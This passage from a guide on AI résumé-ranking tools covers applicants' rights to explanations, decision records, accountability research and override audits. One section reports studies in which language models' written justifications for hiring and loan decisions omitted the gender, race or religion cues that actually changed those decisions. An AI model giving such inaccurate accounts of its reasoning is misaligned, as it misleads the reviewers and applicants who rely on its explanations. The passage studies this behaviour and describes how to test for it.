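No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a vendor like Eightfold counts as a reporting agency. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) suggests that Eightfold may not, because it arguably doesn't assemble information in order to provide reports to third parties. The applicants' argument looks stronger where a vendor adds its own data than where it only sorts the CVs an employer sends it.

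### Explaining the score and explaining the decision

A right to see or dispute a score would help some rejected applicants much more than others. An explanation of the score describes how the software turned an applicant's data into a number. An explanation of the decision describes why the employer did not choose her. The payroll company could owe quite different answers to the applicant in 14th place and to Carol:

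| | Applicant in 14th place | Carol, ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Why this score? | The software recorded your degree as a vocational course. With a degree you would have had 77 instead of 71. | Your payroll experience and certificate gave you 86, the highest score. |
| Why this decision? | The recruiter read your file but accepted the recommendation not to invite you. | The manager gave more weight to the interview, where the person hired had 66 and you had 64. |

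The 14th-ranked applicant can learn from the first row what to challenge. Carol learns nothing useful from it, because the score favoured her. She needs the second row, which the company can supply only if the manager can say what he relied on.

In Colorado, an applicant will have rights to both kinds of information from 1 January 2027 if the ranking materially influenced a decision against her. The employer will have to notify applicants before it uses the tool and give further disclosures to those it rejects. A rejected applicant will be able to correct wrong data and ask for a human review or reconsideration. For the 14th-ranked applicant, a useful review would correct the error about her degree before comparing her with the people invited, because checking only that 71 is below 73 would repeat the mistake.

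Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that Article 22 treats as automated. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found her credit too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The company might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, as the first row of the table does for the degree.

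The Court also dealt with trade secrets, which ranking vendors are likely to claim. A company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides what the applicant receives.

This right mostly concerns the score and applies only if the decision counts as automated, so an applicant may not have it if a recruiter properly reviewed her file. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills that gap. It covers decisions that an employer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, which can include a manager's choice after considering the ranking. If the decision significantly affects the applicant in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the employer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. She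 probably can't rely on this before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

Carol could use Article 86 if she had applied in the EU and the manager had based his choice partly on the ranking. If he had ignored the ranking, the employer could say that the decision was not based on it, and she would have to rely on discrimination law instead. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that EU discrimination law does not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whom the employer hired or why, although a refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence against the employer.

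## Recording the final choice so that it can be checked

A manager who has to explain a hiring choice months later will remember whom he hired more clearly than his reasons. The decision record is the file that shows what he saw, the order in which he saw it, whom he chose and why. It is useful only if someone who was not there could use it to find a mistake.

### The fields and what each one tests

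| Field | What a reviewer can test |
|---|---|
| Criteria and weights, with the date the company set them | Whether the manager changed the standard after meeting the candidates |
| Tool version, instructions and inputs | Whether the software read the file correctly and would give the same score again |
| What the manager saw, and when | Whether the score could have influenced his ratings |
| Ratings he made before seeing the score | How far he then moved towards the software |
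| The choice | Whether it was an override |
| Reasons against the nearest alternatives | Whether the same reason would have favoured someone else |
| Evidence cited | Whether the fact exists and supports the reason |
| Approver, if any | Whether a second person examined the evidence or only signed |

The weights and the early ratings are the most valuable entries in the record, because the manager makes them before he has a choice to defend. He writes his reasons afterwards, when he can fit them to the candidate he prefers.

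The record needs the model version and the full instructions, including any text about the company, because the product's name alone does not identify the tool. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested language models on pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, and found that racial bias reversed direction between model generations and depended on the instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate, and in a simple test four open-source models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at nearly the same rates. When the researchers added an employer's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for one model rose from 2 percentage points to 11.

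If the software compares files with one another, the record also needs to include the order in which it received them. Two of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the weaker of two résumés more than half the time when it came second.

Other information may also have influenced the manager. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser, in *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted?*, studied a multinational company whose managers temporarily could not see employees' self-ratings. The managers' ratings then followed the self-ratings less closely, but the gender and race gaps stayed the same because managers anchored on the previous years' ratings. At the payroll company, a referral email or a remark from the recruiter could have a similar effect, so the record should mention any the manager received.

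Software can log the version, the inputs and the times automatically. The manager has to supply the ratings and the reasons, but he only needs to explain why he rejected the candidates who came closest, usually the highest-ranked finalist he passed over and his own second choice.

### Two records of one override

Suppose the payroll manager hires the fifth-ranked finalist, who has a ranking score of 77, over the first, who has 86. His record could look like this:

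> Hired the 5th-ranked applicant. Considered the ranking and all interviews. Strong communicator and a better fit for the team. Approved by HR.

Or it could look like this:

> On 2 March, before any interview, we set the weights at 50% for the ranking score and 50% for the structured interview. We ran CV ranker version 4.2 on 5 March and have attached the instructions, CVs and output. The manager saw ten CVs without scores or ranks on 9 March, and saw the scores on 13 March. Two interviewers marked separately, and their average marks, saved on 12 March, were 76 for the 5th-ranked applicant, 69 for the 2nd-ranked and 64 for the 1st-ranked. The weighted totals were 76.5, 75.5 and 75 respectively. We chose the 5th-ranked applicant because of the answers to question 4, which asked about an underpayment found after the tax return had gone in. The 5th-ranked applicant gave every step in the marking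 guide, while the other two left out the corrected return, as both interviewers' answer sheets show. The approver was the finance director, who read the answer sheets on 14 March.

A reviewer could find errors in the second record by redoing the sums, checking the log to see whether the interviewers saved their marks before the scores appeared, or reading the first-ranked applicant's answer to question 4 and finding the step that the record lists as missing. The first record can't be checked in these ways because it contains nothing specific. The manager could have written "better fit" about any of the ten finalists. Equality Action Center's *Identifying Bias in Performance Evaluations* (2025) advises anyone who comments on "culture fit" to define it first and keep track of whether they apply it consistently. The first record does neither, and "Approved by HR" does not show what HR looked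 at.

The second record also shows how close the choice was. If the ranking and the interview each have a validity of 0.4 and their errors are independent, the fifth-ranked applicant has only about a 53% chance of outperforming the first. She has the higher total only if the interview counts for more than 43% of it. Because the result depends on the weights, the date beside them is stronger evidence than the sentence about question 4. It shows that the manager did not choose the weights to suit her.

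A detailed record can still be one-sided. Fischer and Breaugh found in *An Investigation of Interviewer Note Taking in the Field* that interviewers who took more notes, and more detailed ones, gave applicants higher ratings. Good answers may give interviewers more to write down, or interviewers may write more about people they like. A reviewer who finds a page about the fifth-ranked applicant and two lines about the first should ask whether the manager looked equally hard for evidence about both.

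### Answering for the procedure or for the result

Keeping records may also change how managers judge candidates, since they know that someone could ask them to justify their choices. Psychologists call this expectation "accountability". In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on it and found that it reduces some biases and strengthens others, depending on who will ask, when people learn that they will be asked, and what they will have to justify.

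People who know what their audience wants tend to adopt that view to save effort. If they don't know, and haven't yet committed themselves, they are more likely to look for objections to their own reasoning. Once they have committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock says that "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" improves judgement and that most other kinds of accountability don't.

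The payroll company should therefore tell the manager before the interviews that someone he respects may ask how he chose. If he learns only after making the offer that he has to explain it, he will mostly defend it. The person who may ask should not let him know whether she prefers managers to follow the ranking.

The company also has to decide whether the manager answers for his procedure or for how the new administrator turns out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory experiments mostly favour holding people accountable for procedure. For example, Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) found that answering for their procedure made students more attentive when judging recorded interviews. One proposed explanation is that answering for results makes people anxious and more rigid in their thinking, while those who answer for procedure can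 feel safe if they work carefully.

Making managers answer for results could also encourage overrides. Patil and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people accountable for accuracy were less likely to use a simple rule the experimenters had given them and looked for something better instead. A manager whose bonus depends on his hires may likewise abandon a useful ranking because he thinks he can beat it.

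Having to justify a procedure can also bias the choice. In a 2006 study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li, this pressure made people more prone to the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. If two finalists are equally strong and a third is a weaker version of one of them, an employer can easily defend choosing that one by writing "she beats him on everything", but this doesn't show that she is better than the other strong finalist.

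The advantage of procedure also depends on the task. According to Patil and colleagues, the experiments in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) showed a benefit in simple analytical tasks but not in those where the meaning of one fact depends on another. Combining test and interview marks is the first kind of task, while choosing a director to work with a particular board may be closer to the second.

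Holding people accountable for both process and outcome may work best when feedback arrives regularly. In the 2017 forecasting study *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for process alone. Forecasters learn fairly soon whether they were right, but a manager who hires one payroll administrator a year learns so little from each result that the company should judge him mainly on procedure. In their 2022 meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici still describe the earlier research as inconclusive.

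In most of these experiments, participants who had to justify their procedure did not know what the experimenter considered a good one, so they had to think about it. Office employees generally do know, and Patil and colleagues warn that they may then follow the accepted steps as a ritual, even when the steps are poor.

The evidence that accountability reduces discrimination has weakened since 2022. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024), a review, describes experiments in which students favoured their own group less when they expected to justify their decisions, but the rewards they handed out were hypothetical. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (2022) tested accountability on people judging candidates, in two studies with roughly 1,000 and 740 participants in each comparison. Accountability changed neither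 their preference for attractive people nor their ability to tell good candidates from weak ones by more than 0.03 standard deviations. Making a specific plan in advance reduced the preference by about 0.2 standard deviations, and a delay before deciding improved the ability by 0.2 to 0.3.

The best workplace evidence is *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations*, published in July 2026. In the experiment, 3,266 managers at one company rated 17,149 employees. The researchers found no evidence that accountability narrowed the rating gap between White and minority employees, and they think neither a small sample nor inattentive managers explains this. Similar wording did change decisions in an online experiment, so results from hypothetical choices may not carry over to real ones.

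Accountability might do more in hiring, where managers know applicants much less well than they know their own staff. But an employer shouldn't expect a form to make its managers fairer. The stronger reason to keep records is that they let someone else find mistakes and patterns the managers miss.

### Explanations and justifications that software writes

An accurate explanation of a candidate's score may still be a poor reason to hire that person. Many ranking tools provide these explanations, and a manager may be tempted to copy one into the record as his reason. For example, "Eight years in payroll added nine points" may explain a score accurately, but experience predicts little about job performance. The manager still needs evidence that whatever raised the score matters in this job.

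A language model's explanation may also be inaccurate. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to reason in writing and then decide whether to interview applicants. They changed one feature of the résumés at a time, such as the first name, and looked for features that shifted the decisions significantly. They called an influence unverbalised if the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

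Every model had at least one such influence in the hiring task. Nearly all concerned gender or race, and they shifted interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points, always in favour of women or applicants whose résumés identified them as Black. One model also preferred Spanish speakers, although the job description did not mention languages.

In a loan example from the same study, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, and its written reason was the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and a person who read only one of them would have found nothing wrong with it.

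Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in hiring. In one test, changing the signs of an applicant's race or gender reversed a model's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never acknowledged either factor. Both their study and the one by Arcuschin and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different biases or disclose more. The xAI model in the later study already mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the others.

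A reviewer can test an explanation by changing one fact in the saved inputs and running the software again. If the explanation is that a missing certificate lowered the score, adding the certificate should raise it. To detect a small bias, the company has to run this test on hundreds of old résumés, because a shift of 5 percentage points changes the decision for a net 5 applicants in 100. It can do so only if it kept the inputs and can still use the same version of the software.

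A manager can also make his choice first and ask a language model to write the justification. The model will probably produce a relevant, well-organised paragraph from the two CVs, but the CVs don't show why he chose as he did. If he had picked the other finalist, the model could have written an equally good paragraph for her. The studies above concern models that explain their own decisions, and none tested this use. The problem is more basic here because the model took no part in the choice.

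If a manager used a language model to write the justification for his choice, a reviewer can ask the same model to justify the opposite choice. If the second justification is as persuasive as the first, neither is evidence of how the manager decided. The manager can reasonably use a model to tidy up notes he wrote at the time of the decision, provided the record includes the original notes and his instructions to the model.

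### Auditing many records

A single record can expose a false statement, but an employer needs many records to see a manager's habits. Bias Interrupters (2024), a toolkit on performance evaluations, recommends keeping figures for each supervisor, each department and the whole organisation. An employer can track override rates at the same three levels.

A manager can have a high override rate by chance. Suppose 20 managers each make 30 hires, with a 20% chance of overriding the ranking on each hire. Each manager has only about a 6% chance of making ten or more overrides, but there is about a 72% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The auditor should therefore treat a high rate as a reason to read that manager's records rather than as a finding against the manager.

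Telling managers how they compare with their colleagues can change what they do. Hartwell and Campion, in *Getting on the Same Page*, studied more than 20,000 structured interviews by over 100 interviewers. After feedback on how their ratings compared with other interviewers' ratings, lenient and severe interviewers moved closer to the average. This helps with interview ratings, which should mean the same thing whoever gives them. Similar feedback on override rates could do harm, because a manager who has better information than his colleagues may be right to override more often.

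The auditor should also count how many applicants from each group the recruiter removes from the software's shortlists. Suppose the software shortlists ten applicants for each of 20 vacancies, 120 men and 80 women in all. The recruiter replaces 16 of the men (13%) and 24 of the women (30%) with lower-ranked applicants. If sex played no part in the removals, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time. There may still be good reasons for removing the women, so the auditor should read their files and compare the reasons with those given for the men. Such patterns can be seen sooner in shortlists than in final choices, because each vacancy has ten shortlist places and only one hire.

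If the auditor reads only overrides, she will miss every mistake that people accepted. Suppose 8 of the 170 unread files at the payroll company contain a serious error, such as a misread degree. A random sample of 20 files has about a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 40 about an 89% chance. At five minutes a file, the larger sample takes a little over three hours. The auditor should mix in some overridden cases and judge each file before she learns what the recruiter decided, so that she doesn't look for reasons to agree.

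Later performance is the most obvious test of overrides and the hardest to carry out. Suppose the company has records of 60 overrides and 60 ordinary hires, and counts a hire as a success if the person is still there after a year and doing satisfactory work. Of the people hired through overrides, 42 succeed (70%), compared with 48 of the others (80%). The uncertainty in the difference is:

**standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.079**

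The gap of 0.10 is only about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 20% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from overrides doing 25 points worse to overrides doing 5 points better. If the true difference is 10 points, an audit of this size has only about a 25% chance of detecting it. The company would need about 290 hires of each kind to raise that chance to 80%.

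Even with enough hires, this comparison can condemn good overrides. Take the manager from the earlier calculation who chooses between the first and fifth applicants and whose impressions correlate at 0.4 with the part of performance that the scores miss. He overrides only when that raises expected performance. The results, in standard deviations above the average applicant, are:

| Person | Expected performance |
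|---|---|
| Fifth-ranked applicant, hired through an override | 1.11 |
| First-ranked applicant, passed over in that override | 0.79 |
| First-ranked applicant, hired when he follows the ranking | 1.22 |

The people he hires by overriding the ranking do better than those he passed over, by 0.32 on average, but worse than his other hires. He follows the ranking when the top-ranked applicant also impresses him, so his other hires have both the score and his impression in their favour.

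The company will never see the 0.79, because rejected applicants have no performance record. It can partly make up for this as Hoffman and colleagues did, by comparing managers or by following people it passed over and hired later. A large employer could also draw lots between the two finalists in some cases where a manager proposes an override. That would make the groups comparable, but some managers would resent losing the candidate they wanted.

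A manager who overrides the ranking should not be the only judge of whether the override succeeded, because he has a reason to rate his own choice well. Payroll errors, or a rating from someone who doesn't know how the person was ranked, would be better evidence.

### What the records cost

Keeping these records takes little time if the company concentrates on the final choices. Ten extra minutes for each of 100 vacancies adds up to about 17 hours a year. Applicants rejected under the same cut-off can share one record because the reason is the same.

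People who fill in many forms soon reuse their sentences. Reviewers used to be able to find stock phrases by searching for identical text, but a language model can word the same empty reason differently each time. A reviewer will learn more by picking one cited fact from each record and looking for it in the candidate's file. Short fields for a mark, a date or a document also leave less room for padding than a "comments" box.

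A fuller record also holds more private information. The applicant who cared for her father may have told one interviewer about it, but everyone who later opens the file could read it. The company should keep only what is relevant to the choice, limit who can read it, and set a deletion date that complies with applicable retention laws. It needs applicants' sex or ethnicity to audit overrides by group, but can store these details separately, where the auditor can see them without the manager having access. Under the GDPR, applicants can generally request a copy of the personal data an employer holds about them, so interviewers should write notes they would be willing to let the applicant read.

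The most serious drawback is that managers may follow the ranking to avoid the paperwork. Using the same form for agreement and for overrides reduces the temptation, but "highest score" will always be quicker to write than an account of question 4. A fall in overrides after the form is introduced could mean that managers have stopped overriding the ranking for their weakest reasons, or that they have stopped acting on good ones. The ratings they saved before seeing the score help to distinguish these explanations, because the auditor can look for cases where a manager's own ratings clearly favoured one finalist but the manager hired the software's first choice instead, and ask why.
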